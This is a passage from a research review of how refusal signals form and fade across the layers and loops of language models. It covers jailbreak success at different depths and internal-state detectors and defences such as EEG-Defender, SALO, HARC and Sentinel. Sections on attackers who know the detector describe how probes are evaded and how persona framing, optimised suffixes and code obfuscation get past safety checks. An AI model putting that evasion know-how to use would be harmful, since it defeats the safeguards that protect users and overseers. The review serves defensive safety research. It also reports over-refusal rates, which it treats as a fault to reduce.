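The researchers also added the direction to models running a single loop. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, refusals of harmful requests rose from 32% to 91% and refusals of harmless ones from 49% to 69%, which moved the refusal gap from −0.17 to +0.22. A random vector of the same length moved the gap to −0.05, so nearly a third of the improvement may come from disturbing the model. In the other two models, the direction increased both kinds of refusal by similar amounts. Adding the direction did not reliably make the models refuse the right requests, so later loops evidently do more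 than strengthen one fixed signal.

### Choosing a depth for each request

Ouro models have a built-in gate that can stop the loops early. The researchers concluded that this gate does not help protect the model from harmful requests. It might do so without further training if it gave those requests more loops, but the average stopping points for harmful and harmless requests never differed by more than 0.058 of a loop.

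That conclusion is too strong for Ouro-1.4B. When set to stop earliest, the gate used 46% of the full computation and kept a refusal gap of 0.703, compared with 0.466 for a fixed depth using the same amount of computation. The gate probably gave extra loops to the requests that needed them, even though harmful requests did not get more loops on average. In the two Thinking models, the gate did about as well as a fixed depth.

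The researchers also simulated a rule that used correct labels of which requests were harmful to set one depth for those and another for the rest. It did little better than using one depth for every request. A second simulated rule used the model's behavior at every depth to choose the best one for each request. With this rule, Ouro-1.4B reached a refusal gap of 0.896 with an average of only 1.5 loops, compared with 0.712 with four loops before filtering.

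Some requests must therefore get the right response after fewer than four loops but the wrong one after four, which resembles overthinking in image classifiers. The ceiling is inflated in the same way because the rule picks the best of four attempts. At one loop, Ouro-1.4B often refuses harmless requests and answers harmful ones, so it will sometimes be right by luck.

### Training at random depths

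Standard safety training scores only the output of the final loop, so nothing forces the model to refuse correctly in earlier loops. The researchers tested whether this explains the missing refusals by training Ouro-1.4B in three ways on the same data. They scored only the final loop in one version, a mixture of loops weighted by the exit gate in another, and one randomly chosen loop for each example in the third.

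| Training | Harmless requests refused, 1 loop | Refusal gap, 1 loop | Refusal gap, 2 loops | Refusal gap, 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 40.0% | 0.264 | 0.565 | 0.737 |
| Final loop | 86.5% | 0.118 | 0.539 | 0.741 |
| Exit-gate mixture | 92.6% | 0.066 | 0.612 | 0.737 |
| Random loop | 58.5% | 0.399 | 0.701 | 0.797 |

All three training methods reduced harmful compliance at one loop to below 1%, but final-loop training did so by making the one-loop model refuse nearly everything. Random-loop training preserved more of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Its one-loop refusal gap averaged 0.430 over three training runs, compared with 0.066 for final-loop training, and the ranges did not overlap.

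The method is still far from a complete fix. The model refused 58.5% of harmless requests, which makes it hardly usable, and its maths accuracy at one loop fell from 0.433 to 0.300. Accuracy at full depth was unchanged at 0.783 in the main run but averaged 0.750 over the three runs. In Huginn, random-loop training cut harmful compliance at four loops from 19.4% to 4.0%. But the refusal gap was smaller than with final-loop training at every tested depth of four or more loops, presumably because the model also refused more harmless requests.

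Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had less success with a related idea in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*. When they applied preference optimisation to all four loops of Ouro-1.4B at once, jailbreaks succeeded 21.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when they trained only the last loop. Scoring every depth may help with plain requests without making the model harder to jailbreak. However, the two studies also used different training data and methods, so the number of loops scored may not explain the difference.

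### Removing layers from an ordinary model

*Running Fewer Loops* includes a control in which the researchers removed layers from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model with 28 layers. Each of those layers has its own weights, whereas loops reuse the same ones. The researchers treat removing layers as the closest equivalent to running fewer loops, which implies that they cut layers from the end.

| Layers kept | Answers passing the text filter | Maths accuracy | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
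|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 99.6% | 0.733 | 80.3% | 5.3% |
| 27 | 98.1% | 0.633 | 78.4% | 5.3% |
| 26 | 35.0% | 0.458 | 67.0% | 0% |
| 24 | 14.2% | 0.058 | 56.8% | 12.5% |
| 18 | 44.6% | 0 | 100% | 98.5% |

With 26 layers, the model kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 63% of its maths accuracy, so ability declined faster than refusal, the opposite of what happened in the loop models. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct showed the same pattern with one layer removed. The near-total "refusal" at 18 layers is misleading because the model could not answer anything.

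Removing only the last layer, the mildest cut, is the most informative test of suppression. If that layer suppressed refusals, Qwen3-1.7B should have refused more harmful requests without it, but the rate fell slightly, from 80.3% to 78.4%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it fell from 98.5% to 97.9%. These small drops also suggest that the last layer is not essential for refusal in these models. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Howard and colleagues found that "sorry" was already the leading prediction several layers before the end. A last layer that only strengthens a leading word could be removed without changing the answer.

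### Skipping layers token by token

Li and Harris tested layers in the second half of a larger model without removing them all. They studied FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that selects which of layers 17 to 32 to run for each token. As mentioned earlier, skipping layers in this model raised harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 8% to 42%. They then restored the skipped layers while the model processed the prompt, while it generated the answer, or during both.

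| When the skipped layers ran | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 41.7% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| While reading the prompt | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
| While writing the answer | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| Both | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

Running the skipped layers on the prompt alone restored most of the lost safety but more than doubled refusals of harmless requests. Those refusals fell again when the layers also ran on the answer. Attention carries information from the prompt to later tokens, so skipping a layer on the prompt can remove a signal from the whole answer. Running the layers only on the answer raised the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 11.9% to 13.2%, but this change is too small to be good evidence that these layers suppress refusal.

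Li and Harris next restored one layer at a time while the model processed the prompt, using a set of prompts where FlexiDepth gave harmful answers in 50.0% of cases. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 reduced this to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 reduced it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32, the last, made no difference. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 32 prompts, so small differences between layers may mean little. The large effect of layers 18 and 20 is easier to trust and fits the evidence from Llama-3.1-8B that MLPs in layers 14 to 18 help turn recognition into refusal.

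They also report that restoring some layers made the answers less safe. The suppression picture predicts this kind of result, but it may have another cause. A restored layer receives a residual stream that lacks the updates from the layers that are still skipped, and it may work poorly on this unusual input even if it supports refusal in the complete model.

A probe detected harm at layer 16 with an AUC of 0.946, so the researchers looked for requests where skipping or restoring a single later layer reversed the outcome. Counting only cases where two automatic judges agreed, six refusals became harmful answers when the model skipped one layer, and one harmful answer became a refusal when the model ran a missing layer. Another 170 refusals did not change. All seven reversals suggest that the later layer helped produce a refusal, but the unchanged cases show that a single layer seldom decides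 the outcome.

In another example, the researchers copied the layer 16 state from a request for an attack tutorial into a harmless request about repairing security flaws. The model began with "I am not capable of providing tutorials" and then explained the repairs anyway. A random vector of the same length did not produce this opening. The copied state seems to have led later layers to produce part of a refusal.

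### A router that learns which layers to skip

Li and Harris used these findings to build SafeDepth, which decides for each token and layer whether to run the layer. A small network called a router makes the choice from the token's current vector, the layer number and whether the model is reading or writing. When it skips layer $\ell$, an adapter supplies a cheap substitute:

$$\tilde h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + W_{\text{up}}\,\phi\big(W_{\text{down}}\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\big)$$

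Here $\mathrm{LN}$ is a normalisation, $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, and the two matrices reduce the vector to fewer dimensions and then expand it again. The model still computes the information that later tokens need to attend to the skipped position.

Training first teaches the router to save computation while preserving the model's usual output. It then looks for decisions that affect safety. When an answer is unsafe, the method reverses the choices at one layer for all prompt tokens and generates the answer again. If the new answer is safe, it tries the change on one token at a time to find where it matters. It can turn layers off as well as on, and it tries combinations when no single change works. The router then learns to prefer the successful changes by minimising

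$$-\log\frac{\sum_{G\in\mathcal P}e^{S(G)}}{\sum_{G\in\mathcal C}e^{S(G)}}$$

where $\mathcal C$ contains all the changes tried for a request, $\mathcal P$ contains those that made the answer safe, and $S(G)$ is the router's score for change $G$. Harmless requests act as a check against learning to refuse everything.

| Test | Full model | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 8.3% | 41.7% | 30.2% |
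| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 3.8% | 11.9% | 5.7% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.0% | 55.4% | 25.3% |
| Harmful answers, JailbreakBench attacks | 4.5% | 41.0% | 21.0% |
| Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | 0.3% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 4.4% | 12.0% | 4.0% |

SafeDepth is safer than FlexiDepth on every test but less safe than the full model on all five sets of harmful requests. This is some evidence against the idea that late layers suppress refusals. The router could skip any of the 32 layers, and its training rewarded changes that made answers safe. If some late layers mainly suppressed refusals, the router could have improved on the full model by skipping them. The evidence is not decisive, because the router also had to save computation and started from a version that gave harmful answers on 46.8% of WildJailbreak prompts. SafeDepth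 also refuses fewer harmless WildJailbreak prompts than the full model does (9% compared with 22%).

The computation saved by skipping layers depends on the task. On maths problems, the layer-skipping model used 30% less computation than the full model and scored 66.6% instead of 70.4%. On harmful WildJailbreak requests, it used about a third more computation than the full model because its answers were twice as long on average. Refusals are short, so a model that refuses less often can use more computation even if it skips layers.

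### Jailbreaks that succeed more often at greater depth

Two studies of jailbreaks seem to support suppression, because the models were harder to attack when they stopped before their later layers. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, added exits after layers 15, 18 and 21 of two 32-layer models. They trained one extra layer at each exit to imitate the full model's predictions on ordinary text, and kept the original weights fixed. They then optimised an adversarial suffix separately for each exit, using 50 harmful requests from each of two collections. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, along with scores on two multiple-choice tests of ability.

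| Exit | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench | MMLU (knowledge) | HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15 | 4% | 2% | 31.0% | 51.9% |
| Layer 18 | 12% | 0% | 61.4% | 58.1% |
| Layer 21 | 12% | 12% | 62.6% | 63.5% |
| Full model | 28% | 28% | 62.1% | 79.2% |

In Llama-2-7B, depth mattered much less. Attacks succeeded on 36% of HarmBench requests at layer 15 and 44% at full depth. On AdvBench, they succeeded on 46% of requests at layer 15 and 54% at full depth.

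It is unclear whether either model refused harmful requests before the attack. Najmuldeen and Mousavi describe the original model as safety-aligned in their introduction, but in their experimental set-up they refer to pretrained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and mention no chat version. They also don't report how often the models gave harmful answers without the attack. If these were base models, the results mostly measure how well each exit can follow the attack and write a harmful answer.

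Lost ability is a plausible explanation for the Llama-3-8B result at layer 15, where the MMLU score is close to the 25% expected from guessing. It cannot be the whole explanation at layer 18, where MMLU has almost recovered but attacks still succeed much less often than on the full model. However, HellaSwag is still 21 points lower at layer 18 than on the full model, and neither test measures the ability to write a long, coherent answer. The attack may also have needed more than the 150 steps it was given, since its final loss at layer 15 was still about three times as high as on the full model.

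Wang and colleagues found a similar trend in the original Ouro models, using three kinds of attack. They built attacks against each of the four depths and tested every attack at all four, so the averages do not simply reflect which depth an attack targeted.

| Model and requests | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, plain | 25.9% | 39.3% | 26.9% | 24.4% |
| Ouro-1.4B, jailbreaks | 29.9% | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
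| Ouro-2.6B, plain | 41.1% | 21.7% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Ouro-2.6B, jailbreaks | 48.1% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 71.5% |

The rate of harmful answers to plain requests shows no steady trend as loops are added, while jailbreaks succeed more often. Extra loops may simply make the model better at following the attacker's prompt. Not every attack works better with more loops, however. In *Running Fewer Loops*, a persona prompt got harmful help from Ouro-2.6B-Thinking on 72% of requests at full depth and 83% at one loop.

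### Why the tests disagree

The results disagree partly because the models produce text in different ways after layers are skipped. An Ouro model can answer fluently after two loops, so a missing refusal is informative, whereas removing even a few layers from an ordinary model soon makes its text incoherent. The exits in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B learn to imitate the full model, so they may refuse earlier than the model itself would. The tuned lens has the same weakness. FlexiDepth avoids both problems because the layers it runs can still write a refusal if they receive the right signal.

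The results also depend on which requests are tested. A plain harmful request mainly tests whether the model refuses. A jailbreak succeeds only if the model can also follow an unusual prompt and write a harmful answer, and both abilities tend to improve with depth. Attack success can therefore rise with depth even while the model gets better at refusing plain requests.

These differences do not explain every sign of overwriting. After Wang and colleagues trained Ouro-1.4B with preference optimisation on its final loop, jailbreaks succeeded 2.7% of the time at two loops and 35.4% at four. Because they used the same prompts at each depth, at least 32.7% of the attacks must have failed at two loops and succeeded at four. This is closer to the pattern that suppression requires than any result in the studies of ordinary models. However, the study did not filter for text quality, so some of the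 failures at two loops may have been broken text instead of refusals.

The later loops also corrected a serious tendency to refuse harmless requests. The same trained model refused 63% of the harmless requests in XSTest when run for two loops, but only 2% when run for four. The extra loops seem to have removed necessary refusals along with unnecessary ones. Whether that counts as suppressing safety depends on whether they could have removed the unnecessary refusals without losing the necessary ones.

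Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that they could. Their method, SafeBridge, adds the state from loop 2 to later loops, adjusts each loop separately and trains on labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. It cut the average success rate of jailbreaks on Ouro-1.4B to 4.6%, while refusals of harmless XSTest requests at four loops rose only to 6%. In a smaller test, training on the safety labels contributed more than the connection from loop 2. Attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time with the complete method, 7.7% without the connection and 20.8% without the part of the training that used the labels.

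## Defences that use what the layers show

A defence based on these findings has to assume a particular fault. If the harm signal fades before the output, a system can read it earlier. If the signal survives but produces no refusal, developers can strengthen the link between the two. (Earlier sections covered fixes for other faults, including damping late attention, intervening at the first token, random-depth training and safety-aware routing.)

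### Votes from the early layers

EEG-Defender, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a simple response to a fading signal. It uses the nearest-average classifiers described earlier, where $g_{0,i}$ and $g_{1,i}$ are the average last-token states at layer $i$ for harmless prompts and for refused harmful ones. A new prompt with state $e_i$ gets one vote per layer:

$$c_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \cos(e_i, g_{1,i}) > \cos(e_i, g_{0,i})\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

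The system adds up the votes from the first 75% of the layers. If the total exceeds a threshold, it stops the model and returns a standard refusal. In a 32-layer model, 24 layers vote, and the threshold was 12 for Vicuna and 11 for Llama 2. The system therefore refuses a prompt that looks harmful in 14 of those layers, even if it looks harmless in the other 10.

Unlike an ordinary early exit, EEG-Defender supplies the refusal itself, so the early layers only have to detect harm. An early exit alone is less dependable, and in Najmuldeen and Mousavi's tests it helped far more in one model than in the other.

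Zhao and colleagues tested EEG-Defender on 750 jailbreak prompts of ten kinds and 300 harmless prompts.

| | Vicuna-7B, before → after | Llama-2-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average | 87.3% → 8.4% | 27.1% → 5.7% |
| Attack success, PAIR rewriting | 99% → 30% | 90% → 40% |
| Harmless prompts answered | 95.7% → 89.0% | 94.3% → 92.3% |

Letting every layer vote made the defence somewhat worse on Vicuna. This supports leaving out the last layers but, for the reasons given earlier, does not show that they erase anything.

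The harmless prompts came from a general test of helpfulness, so the results provide little evidence about over-refusal of requests that merely sound dangerous. None of the ten attacks targeted the votes. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists EEG-Defender as handling neither case.

### Following the signal across tokens and layers

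EEG-Defender reads only the last token, where the signal from a request in the middle of a long prompt may be weak. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained last-token probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then put harmful requests inside jailbreak templates. Detection fell from 95% to 72% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 95% to 64% in OLMo3-7B. Whenever Doda could locate the original request inside a missed prompt, the same probe detected the request when applied to its tokens.

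The probe gives a high score to some token in almost any prompt, so what looks like a signal fading across token positions may not be one. Using each prompt's highest token score flagged every jailbreak, but also every harmless XSTest prompt. A method that uses the whole sequence did better. It compresses each token's state to 64 numbers and compares how likely the sequence is under two statistical models, one fitted to harmful prompts and one to harmless prompts. In three language models, it caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 23% to 36% for the last-token probe. Doda did not test harmless requests in the jailbreak templates, so some of the improvement may come from detecting the templates.

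SALO, the detector in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, reads layers and tokens together. Its designers first patched states from harmful requests into matching harmless ones. Across 40 pairs, patches caused refusals most often in the middle layers at the tokens just after the harmful word, and less often at the last token. Because these models process text from left to right, a suffix cannot change the states at the tokens before it, so a detector that reads those tokens should still find the harmful request. This reasoning does not cover attacks that reword the request or add text before it.

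SALO arranges the states from a window of layers as a grid of layers by tokens. Small filters slide over the grid, each covering three adjacent layers and two, three or five adjacent tokens. SALO keeps the strongest response from each filter and combines these responses into one score. The designers trained it on about 5,500 prompts after removing known jailbreaks, and set the threshold so that SALO flagged 10% of harmless XSTest prompts. The table compares SALO with a linear probe.

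| Share detected, linear probe / SALO | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 99.0% / 99.0% | 98.7% / 99.0% | 93.4% / 98.3% |
| Answer forced to begin with agreement | 96.5% / 99.4% | 68.1% / 99.4% | 87.3% / 98.8% |
| Optimised suffix | 82.9% / 88.3% | 71.0% / 96.5% | 64.2% / 85.4% |
| Optimised fluent prompt | 99.2% / 98.8% | 32.0% / 98.8% | 98.8% / 100% |

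The improvement is large in Mistral and small in Qwen. In Llama, averaging the filter responses instead of taking the maximum reduced detection of the optimised fluent prompts from 100% to zero, probably because averaging over a long prompt dilutes a brief signal. Taking the maximum works for SALO but failed for Doda's probe, perhaps because SALO's filters learn from every token position while the probe learned only from the last.

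Zhang and colleagues' detector, MTK, compares a new prompt with a fixed set of reference prompts at each layer. It ranks the reference prompts by how close they are to the new one and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. Through the layers, a jailbreak tends to start near harmful prompts and move towards harmless ones, which also fits both erasure and late writing. A detector trained on harmless prompts flags this movement as unusual. In Llama-2-7B, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that look harmful.

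Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, build a jailbreak detector by combining layers that make different mistakes. They train a small probe at every layer, discard the weak ones and record how the rest respond to disguises such as role play or fictional framing. Starting with the best layer, they add another only if its pattern of responses differs enough from those already chosen. A classifier reads the last-token states from the chosen layers, which in Llama-3.1-8B are layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20. On a collection of jailbreak prompts, it reached 91% accuracy, compared with at most 72% for three other internal detectors.

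Liu and colleagues argue that late layers override the harm signal. Some ways of disguising harmful requests reduced refusals by 41% but lowered the performance of mid-layer probes by only 6%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the internal states for original and disguised requests diverged sharply after layer 25. However, these results would also be expected if refusal first forms in the late layers and nothing is overwritten.

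The probes' training data also makes them hard to interpret. The harmful examples came from a dataset of text prompts based on explicit images, and the harmless ones described scenes at home. The probes separated the two groups well after a single layer, which suggests that much of the separation came from differences in vocabulary. None of the listed benchmarks was built to measure over-refusal.

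*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a detector that needs no training and calculates a score from how the model's uncertainty changes across intermediate layers. Google has already deployed trained probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to limit misuse, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Existing probe designs performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long, so the researchers developed new ones. They got the best accuracy with little compute by pairing the probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier.

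### When the attacker knows the detector

An internal detector's score depends on the prompt, so an attacker who has the weights of both the model and the detector can calculate which changes to the prompt would lower the score. A detector that reads one direction at one layer is especially easy to evade. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so a prompt can score low along that direction while the rest of the stream still carries the information the model needs to answer.

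Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested this on a middle-layer probe in Vicuna-7B. The probe separated ordinary harmful and harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.93 but blocked none of the prompts that an attack had adapted to it. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, attacked JBShield, a detector that checks for two concepts at one layer each. They also built a replacement, RTV, which measures similarity to the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens. RTV flags a prompt if these 15 numbers fit neither typical harmless prompts nor typical harmful ones. The table gives the results of attacks by someone who knew the detector.

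| Detector | What it reads | Result | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | one middle layer | no attacks blocked | Alotaibi and Ahmed |
| One-layer version of the multi-layer classifier | one layer | evaded every time | Liu and colleagues |
| JBShield | one layer for each concept | up to 53.4% of attacks succeeded | Derya and Sunar |
| HiddenDetect | similarity to a fixed refusal vector in selected layers | 78% (Llama 2) and 90% (Vicuna) of attacks evaded it and succeeded | Zhang and colleagues |
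| Multi-layer classifier | several layers | evaded up to 58% of the time | Liu and colleagues |
| RTV | three layers, five tokens | 7% of attacks succeeded | Derya and Sunar |
| SALO | a window of layers, all tokens | 84.3% detected, 7% succeeded | *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* |
| MTK | ranks across layers | 85% detected | Zhang and colleagues |

Reading more layers seems to help. Liu and colleagues found that changes which lowered the score in early layers often raised it in later ones, so the attacker had trouble lowering it in every layer at once. But these results can't be used to rank the defences, because the models, attacks and measures differ. For instance, the 58% is the share of prompts that got past the detector, and Liu and colleagues' stated objective for the attack does not include getting a harmful answer.

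In a second test, the researchers also required the attack to keep the prompt's internal states close to those of the refused original. The attack failed, and they concluded that their detector makes this kind of attack infeasible. That conclusion is too strong, because a real attacker would have no reason to accept the extra requirement. SALO's test weighted evasion heavily, and the prompts that got past it often lost their original meaning. A different weighting might have let more harmful requests through.

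The four best results in the table also come from the detectors' own designers. JBShield's designers had tested it against an adapted attack, which succeeded 0% of the time, before Derya and Sunar attacked it. A detector that resists adapted attacks can still miss ordinary ones. RTV caught only 58% of PAIR's fluent rewrites, which nobody had adapted to it. Derya and Sunar also tested RTV on only one model.

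Moving the probe earlier does not solve the problem by itself. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that an early-layer probe separated two collections of harmless text better than it separated harmful from harmless prompts, so it was largely detecting the topic. Stacking safeguards can also make a system refuse too many harmless prompts. When they combined seven safeguards, including both probes, the system's false-refusal rate was 83%.

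### Training harm and refusal to appear together

If the harm signal is present but doesn't lead to a refusal, detection alone leaves the fault in place. Chua and colleagues fine-tune the model so that harmful requests activate both the harmfulness direction $v_{\text{harm}}$ and the refusal direction $v_{\text{ref}}$. They call the method HARC. At a chosen layer, let

$$p_{\text{harm}} = \cos(h_{\text{inst}}, v_{\text{harm}}), \qquad p_{\text{ref}} = \cos(h_{\text{post}}, v_{\text{ref}})$$

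where $h_{\text{inst}}$ is the state at the last token of the instruction and $h_{\text{post}}$ is the state at the formatting token after it. The losses for harmful and harmless prompts are

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m-p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The margin $m$ is the strength each signal should reach on a harmful prompt. Suppose $m$ is 0.3 and a harmful request has $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.4$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.05$, as a persona jailbreak might. The harm term is then zero and the refusal term is 0.25, so training strengthens only the refusal signal. Chua and colleagues call this a coupling loss, but no term ties one signal to the other. Any link has to come from training, which pushes both signals up on harmful prompts and down on harmless ones.

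A matching loss covers the average state over the first 32 tokens of the answer, using directions computed there. Two further terms train the model to write refusals and keep its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original ones. To choose layers, Chua and colleagues use the score

$$\big(1-|\cos(v_{\text{harm}},v_{\text{ref}})|\big)\big(1-|\cos(v'_{\text{harm}},v'_{\text{ref}})|\big)\,|\cos(v_{\text{harm}},v'_{\text{harm}})|\,|\cos(v_{\text{ref}},v'_{\text{ref}})|$$

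where a prime marks a direction computed from the answer. The score is high where harm and refusal are distinct but each keeps much the same direction from prompt to answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, it selected layers 25 to 28.

The table gives the results for that model. Circuit Breakers and RepBend are other methods that reshape internal states. Capability is the average score on five tests.

| Training | Attack success, average | Attack success, code obfuscation | Harmless XSTest requests refused | Capability |
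|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% | 66.8% |
| Refusal examples | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% | 64.7% |
| Preference optimisation | 6.7% | 15.7% | 48.8% | 64.5% |
| Circuit Breakers | 12.0% | 27.7% | 11.3% | 66.6% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 29.5% | 87.8% | 55.1% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% | 67.0% |
| HARC and preference optimisation | 1.5% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 66.0% |

HARC reduced average attack success by a factor of 4.67. Preference optimisation and RepBend reduced it further but made models refuse far more harmless requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, HARC reduced attack success from 63.2% to 13.3%, but adding preference optimisation raised it to 26.0%, so the combination isn't reliably better than HARC alone.

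The coupling loss may not account for all of HARC's gains. Training on refusal examples used the same data but left out both the coupling loss and the term that protects predictions on harmless prompts, so the protective term could account for some of the reduction in over-refusal. Training on refusal examples alone also cut the success rate of PAIR's rewrites from 47.0% to 4.7%, slightly more than HARC, which cut it to 6.0%.

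The choice of late layers is also not well tested, because Chua and colleagues varied only the weights of the loss terms when tuning their method. *TERM* (2026), a defence that changes the residual stream when it detects a jailbreak, suggests that depth can matter greatly. In Llama-3.1-8B, detecting and intervening at layer 12 stopped 99.0% of jailbreaks, and the model refused only 1.2% of harmless XSTest requests. Intervening at layer 32 stopped about as many jailbreaks, but the model refused more than 96% of the harmless requests. Later layers can still process a change made at layer 12 together with the rest of the request, but no layers follow layer 32. HARC may avoid this problem because it trains the model's weights and uses harmless examples to limit false refusals.

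Someone able to retrain the model can undo HARC's changes with only about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed by someone who knows how the method works.

### Choosing a reminder for each request

Weng and colleagues leave the weights alone and add a short reminder to some requests. After the model reads a request, but before it answers, they collect the layer-by-layer measurements behind the perception and decision scores described earlier. A classifier uses these to predict whether the request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it, which gives four possible states. Rules then select one of four actions: no reminder, a reminder about safety, a reminder to be helpful, or both. (They call the method Sentinel, a name that Liu and colleagues also use for their detector.)

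The table gives averages over eight models. The jailbreaks in the second column had already succeeded, and the model had already refused the harmless requests in the last column.

| Method | Jailbreaks that succeed | Ordinary harmless requests refused | Previously refused harmless requests refused again |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 95.97% | 0.00% | 88.73% |
| Helpfulness reminder every time | 68.22% | 0.00% | 59.95% |
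| Safety reminder every time | 30.45% | 2.90% | 85.24% |
| Routing by perception only | 39.94% | 0.00% | 74.32% |
| Routing by decision only | 37.15% | 0.26% | 67.47% |
| Routing by both | 35.17% | 0.13% | 55.72% |

Routing with both measurements reduced the two kinds of error together better than either fixed reminder did. But the first and last columns cover only prompts on which the model had failed, so they are not estimates of error rates in ordinary use. They also leave out harmful requests that the model would have refused without help. If the router mistakenly added a helpfulness reminder to one of those, the model might answer it, and the error would not appear in the table.

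Even the helpfulness reminder cut jailbreak success from 96% to 68%. Reminding a model to be helpful should not make it safer, so adding almost any text after the prompt may disrupt some attacks. Part of the benefit of routing probably comes from this disruption, and a neutral sentence in the same place would have been a useful control.

### Requests the model does not recognise as harmful

Both repairs should work best against persona framing, since it leaves a harm signal that training can build on and a router can detect. Code obfuscation, which leaves almost no such signal in the prompt, is much harder to defend against. HARC reduced the success rate of this attack only from 35% to 29% in Llama-3.1-8B, but from 69% to 24% in the 70-billion-parameter version.

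Chua and colleagues attribute the weak result to the coupling loss, which they say has almost no gradient when a state is nearly orthogonal to both directions. That can't be right for the loss they give, because the derivative of $\cos\theta$ is $-\sin\theta$, so a small rotation changes the cosine most when the two vectors are at right angles. A likelier reason is that the training data contained few or no harmful requests disguised as code, so the model learned to strengthen its response to requests it already recognised. Chua and colleagues suggest including disguised requests when computing the directions.

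Conditional reminders should have trouble with the same kind of attack, because requests disguised as tasks get low perception and decision scores, much as harmless requests do. The router may still learn to recognise particular disguises from its training examples. Weng and colleagues kept all versions of the same underlying request in either the training set or the test set, but the same types of attack could appear in both, so the results do not show how well routing works on a new disguise.

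Detectors that read the prompt also depend on the model recognising a harmful request. The SALO paper warns that its detector may miss encoded requests that the model does not decode, and recommends decoding inputs first or adding a separate filter. SALO can more easily detect a plainly worded request with an optimised suffix, because the suffix does not affect the request's own tokens.

Another option is to keep checking while the model answers. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues found that the states of the answer's tokens carry a stronger and steadier sign of risk than the jailbreak prompt does. Their detector needs no training and adds up this evidence over a sliding window of tokens. It could catch a disguised request once the model starts to write the harmful content plainly. By then the model has written part of the answer, so the system may have to hold back text until the detector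 has checked it. An attack that also disguises the answer could still get through.
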